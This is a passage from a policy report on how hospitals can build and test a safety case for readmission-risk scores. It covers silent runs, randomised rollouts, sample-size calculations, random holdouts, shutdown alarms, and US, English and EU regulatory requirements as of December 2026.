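At UCSF, every patient in the accountable care organisation already got about one call a week for a month. If staff took time from those calls for intensive follow-up, the 3,530 unflagged patients would lose some of that support. About 180 of them would be readmitted even with the current calls, and a 35% rise in that number would offset the 63 readmissions the programme was meant to prevent.

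Readmissions are a slow way to detect such a loss. In the 1,000-discharge hospital, a rise in readmissions among unflagged patients from 6.5% to 7.7% would cancel the programme's whole benefit. Detecting that rise would take records for about 7,200 unflagged patients from before the launch and as many from after it, which is nine months of discharges in each period. The hospital should count follow-up appointments first, because two weeks of records from each period would be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of unflagged patients leaving with one.

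#### Overrides and shutdown

Staff can override a score sensibly only if they can see what it is based on and have time to look. They also need somewhere to record their reasons. If the same reason appears every week, such as the home health care that led Kaiser's case managers to close referrals, the hospital could add it to its eligibility rules so that staff don't have to keep making the same override.

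*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an essay on a health-care AI blog, gives an example of what such records can show. In a Medicare pilot, AI software screens requests for approval before treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. Without a record of both decisions, nobody would have known that clinicians had reversed more than half of the software's non-approvals.

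To support the last claim, the hospital needs limits that trigger action without a meeting. It expects about 44 flags a week, and chance alone would almost never take the number below 24 or above 64. A week outside that range probably means a laboratory feed has failed or someone has changed a code. Staff can test whether these limits work as an alarm by cutting off one input in a copy of the system and checking who notices. They also need to know how they will choose patients without the score the morning after a shutdown.

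### From silent running to full use

Most of this evidence does not exist at the start, so the hospital has to collect it in stages and stop if a claim fails.

The safety case starts with a silent run, in which the software scores every patient but shows nobody the result. Po and colleagues propose one for their hospital. The system would log missing data, scores, outcomes, results by patient group and the nursing work that the flags would have created. The hospital would consider activating the system only after a review against criteria set in advance. Even after activation, a high score would prompt a nurse to assess the patient, not decide where the patient goes.

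In three months of silent running, the 1,000-discharge hospital would flag 573 patients, enough to estimate a positive predictive value of 51% to within about 4 percentage points. The margin would be 13 points for a group that makes up a tenth of those patients. Checks on smaller groups, such as patients who need an interpreter, will take a year or more, and it is better to state this in the safety case than to report finding no difference.

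Next, the hospital runs a small launch, perhaps on two wards for two months, to find out whether the flag reaches the right person before the patient leaves, how many patients answer the phone, how long each call takes, and what staff do when they disagree with the flag. The launch is far too small to show whether readmissions fall. But the hospital can fix these problems easily at this stage, whereas in a trial they would weaken the measured effect.

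The hospital then expands the programme in a way that allows a fair comparison. The simplest way is to randomise flagged patients to the programme or usual care. If staff can't treat patients on the same ward differently, the hospital can randomise the order in which wards start (a stepped-wedge design). Randomising by ward usually takes more patients, because those on the same ward share doctors and routines, which makes their outcomes more alike. In an ordinary trial that assigned whole wards of 200 patients to the programme or usual care, a correlation of just 0.01 between outcomes on the same ward would roughly triple the number of patients needed.

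Each stage has a reporting standard that a hospital can also use as a checklist for its own safety case: TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, DECIDE-AI for small live launches and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials.

### How many patients it takes

The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

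Here p₁ is the rate with usual care and p₂ is the rate with help. Because the difference is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

| Fall or rise to detect | Patients per group | Time to enrol both groups at 191 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions, 51% to 45.9% | 1,500 | 16 months |
| Readmissions, 25% to 22.5% | 4,500 | 4 years |
| The same, if only half the patients take part | 18,500 | 16 years |
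| Readmissions, 8.2% to 7.7% | 46,000 | 40 years |
| Deaths, 4% to 4.4% | 39,500 | 34 years |

The first row is the 1,000-discharge hospital with its unusually good threshold. The second is a more typical case, with one in ten readmissions prevented among patients with a 25% risk. The fourth is the difference Kaiser saw in its trial of lower-risk patients, which enrolled about 5,000 per group. Even a large hospital working alone can hope to confirm an effect only among high-risk patients, and only if most of them take part. Even then, it cannot rule out a modest increase in deaths.

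### Keeping a random holdout

After the full launch, the hospital continues to score everyone, but a computer randomly assigns a small share of flagged patients to usual care. This random holdout keeps the programme's success from distorting the score's accuracy figures and retraining data.

Suppose the hospital withholds the help from one flagged patient in ten, or about 19 a month. Their readmission rate shows how often flagged patients return without the help, and comparing it with the rate among the other flagged patients shows the help's effect. When analysts calculate sensitivity or retrain the model, they can count each held-out patient ten times and leave out the patients who were helped. If the help prevented half of readmissions among those who received it, the raw records would put the score's sensitivity at about 51%, while the weighted records would give the true 65%.

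A small holdout is better for tracking the score's accuracy than for measuring whether the help reduces readmissions. If the hospital held out a tenth of flagged patients, it would have about 229 held-out patients after a year, enough to estimate the positive predictive value to within 6 or 7 percentage points. But to detect a one-tenth reduction in readmissions, it would need about 8,400 flagged patients, nearly four years' worth, compared with 3,000 if it split them equally between help and usual care. It makes sense to start with equal groups while nobody knows whether the help works, then shrink the usual-care group to a tenth.

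If the help prevents one readmission in ten, holding out 19 patients a month means about one extra readmission a month. When there are more flagged patients than places, the holdout causes almost no extra readmissions, because some patients must go without help anyway and a lottery merely replaces first come, first served. If there are enough places for everyone flagged, an ethics committee should agree to the holdout, and clinicians should be able to take a patient out of it if they have a specific reason for concern. The hospital must log those exceptions and analyse every patient in the group the computer assigned them to.

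### What to count besides readmissions

A safety case must address deaths first, because a patient who dies at home is not readmitted. In the Taiwanese data, 233 patients died within 30 days of discharge, and 128 of them had no recorded readmission. If a score is trained on those records, all 128 count as patients who did well. A single hospital will have too few deaths to detect a small rise in mortality, but it can report readmission or death as a combined outcome and have a clinician review each death among flagged and held-out patients.

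Emergency visits and observation stays need to be counted alongside readmissions, because patients can return to hospital without being readmitted. The safest single measure is any unplanned return, however it is billed. A rise in emergency visits is not always bad, since a case manager may have told a patient with chest pain to go. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the records to see why patients came in.

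Staff hours per prevented readmission combine the work and the benefit in one figure. If each enrolled patient takes three hours of calls and paperwork, threshold B uses 573 hours a month to prevent 9.75 readmissions, or 59 hours each. Lowering the threshold to A would take about 495 hours for each additional readmission prevented. The hospital should calculate the figure at both ends of the interval for the effect. If that interval includes zero, the programme may be using 573 hours a month without preventing any readmissions.

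The same monthly report should show how many unflagged patients had an appointment within a week, how many had a medication check, and how long they waited for a call back.

### What a small hospital can do

A hospital with 150 discharges a month would flag about 29 patients a month at threshold B. It would need about 26 years to enrol the 9,000 patients in the table's second row, so it could not realistically measure the effect of its own programme on readmissions.

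A hospital can rely on that evidence if it copies a tested programme and checks that it delivers the programme as tested. If the original nurses reached 90% of patients by phone and its own nurses reach 50%, it cannot expect the original result. It can also run a trial with other hospitals. Ten hospitals of this size would enrol 9,000 flagged patients in under three years, whether they started the programme in random order or randomised patients under one protocol, though differences between the hospitals could raise the number needed.

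Checking the score is easier. One year's discharges would include about 270 readmissions, enough to show whether the score overstates or understates risk by more than about 11% overall, but not whether it does so for smaller groups. Staff can also read the record of every readmitted patient, 22 or 23 a month, which a large hospital cannot do. They can check whether the score flagged the patient, whether the help arrived and whether anything could have prevented the readmission. These reviews won't give a reliable rate, but they will quickly reveal problems such as a broken phone list or a pharmacy that closes before patients get home.

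### What the rules require in December 2026

#### United States

The Food and Drug Administration regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. By law, software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four criteria, which FDA (2026) explains in its January guidance. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a recommendation without dictating one, and must let the professional independently review the basis for that recommendation.

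A single risk score fails the third criterion, because FDA treats it as a specific output. But an FDA official confirmed at a March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against such a score if giving only one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Most readmission scores, which use diagnoses, past admissions and single blood tests to predict readmission within 30 days, probably qualify. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that FDA can withdraw this enforcement discretion whenever it sees a need.

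Some similar software is still a device, including software that predicts heart-failure hospitalisation from daily readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and software that checks hourly readings for deterioration. It is less clear whether a score that automatically enrols patients in a programme is a device. FDA considers how automated a tool is when it judges whether professionals rely on it too heavily, and enrolling patients before anyone has looked at them gives professionals little chance to review the decision.

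Another agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets transparency rules for the health record software it certifies. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supply and give users 31 facts about it, including who paid for it, the data behind it, how well it performs and how they will monitor it. According to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*, the rules cover tools built by other companies if the developer supplies them as part of its product. The rules don't cover a model that a hospital builds for itself.

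ONC has now repealed both duties. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule for Congress. ONC first proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and eventually dropped 14, but it still removed these "model cards". Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the repeal. Some objected that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians.

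For readmission scores, those commenters have the better argument. The first claim in a safety case starts from the vendor's description of its training data and tests, and from January a hospital will have a right to that description only if its contract says so. FDA's guidance recommends that exempt software come with a plain-language account of its data, validation and limits, but the guidance is not binding. The 2024 nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals themselves to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination that arises from their decision-support tools, which is hard to do without knowing what is in them.

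#### England and the European Union

England is the exception in explicitly requiring safety cases. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. Both must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case report. DCB0160 matters most for a readmission score because hazards such as an overloaded call list or a neglected unflagged patient arise from how the hospital uses the score. Neither standard requires a trial, so a hospital could comply fully and still not know whether its programme prevents readmissions.

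The EU's AI Act affects readmission scores mainly through medical-device law. A score is "high-risk" under the Act if it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess, and European rules put much decision-support software in that class. The manufacturer of a high-risk score will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The hospital will have to assign trained staff to that oversight, monitor the tool and keep its logs. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

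### How many hospitals check

Many American hospitals use predictive models that they have not tested on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and only 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, belonged to larger systems or had healthier finances were more likely to have done these evaluations. Other hospitals depend most on what vendors tell them, so they lose the most from the repeal of the model card requirement.

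The survey relies on hospitals' own reports, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full study by patient group to a single AUC. It asked about accuracy and bias, which make up one of the six claims, but it doesn't show how many hospitals know whether their staff keep up with the flags or whether unflagged patients have been left worse off.

### Whether this asks too much

Critics of regulation say demands like these keep useful tools away from patients. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of FDA's stricter 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it held back innovation by imposing conditions the law did not require. ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the repeal itself, that lighter rules will give developers more time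 to work on what providers need and bring more competitors into the market.

The objection has some merit for readmission scores, because an error usually leads to an unnecessary phone call. Delay can also do harm. If the help works as well as Kaiser's, the 1,000-discharge hospital would miss the chance to prevent about 29 readmissions during a three-month silent run, and more than 230 if it spent two years on paperwork first.

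But most of the staged path does not delay care. Patients get help during the small launch, and half the flagged patients get it during a randomised rollout, which may be as many as staff could have helped anyway. The silent run can be short if the vendor has already tested the score at similar hospitals and shares the results. If the help does not work, finding out early lets the hospital move 573 staff hours a month to something that might.

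How much work the paperwork takes also depends on who does it. A vendor can describe its training data once for thousands of customers. If it doesn't, each hospital has to get the same facts separately or go without them, and the total work may well increase. This is a reason to keep the vendor's duties even while relaxing the hospital's.

How much a hospital should have to show depends on what it does with the score. If nurses use LACE to decide who gets one extra call, and everyone else's care stays the same, a few pages on the six claims, plus a yearly check, would be proportionate. If the hospital uses LACE to cancel calls to low-scoring patients or send them home a day earlier, a false negative deprives a patient of care they would otherwise have had, so the hospital should have trial evidence before it starts.
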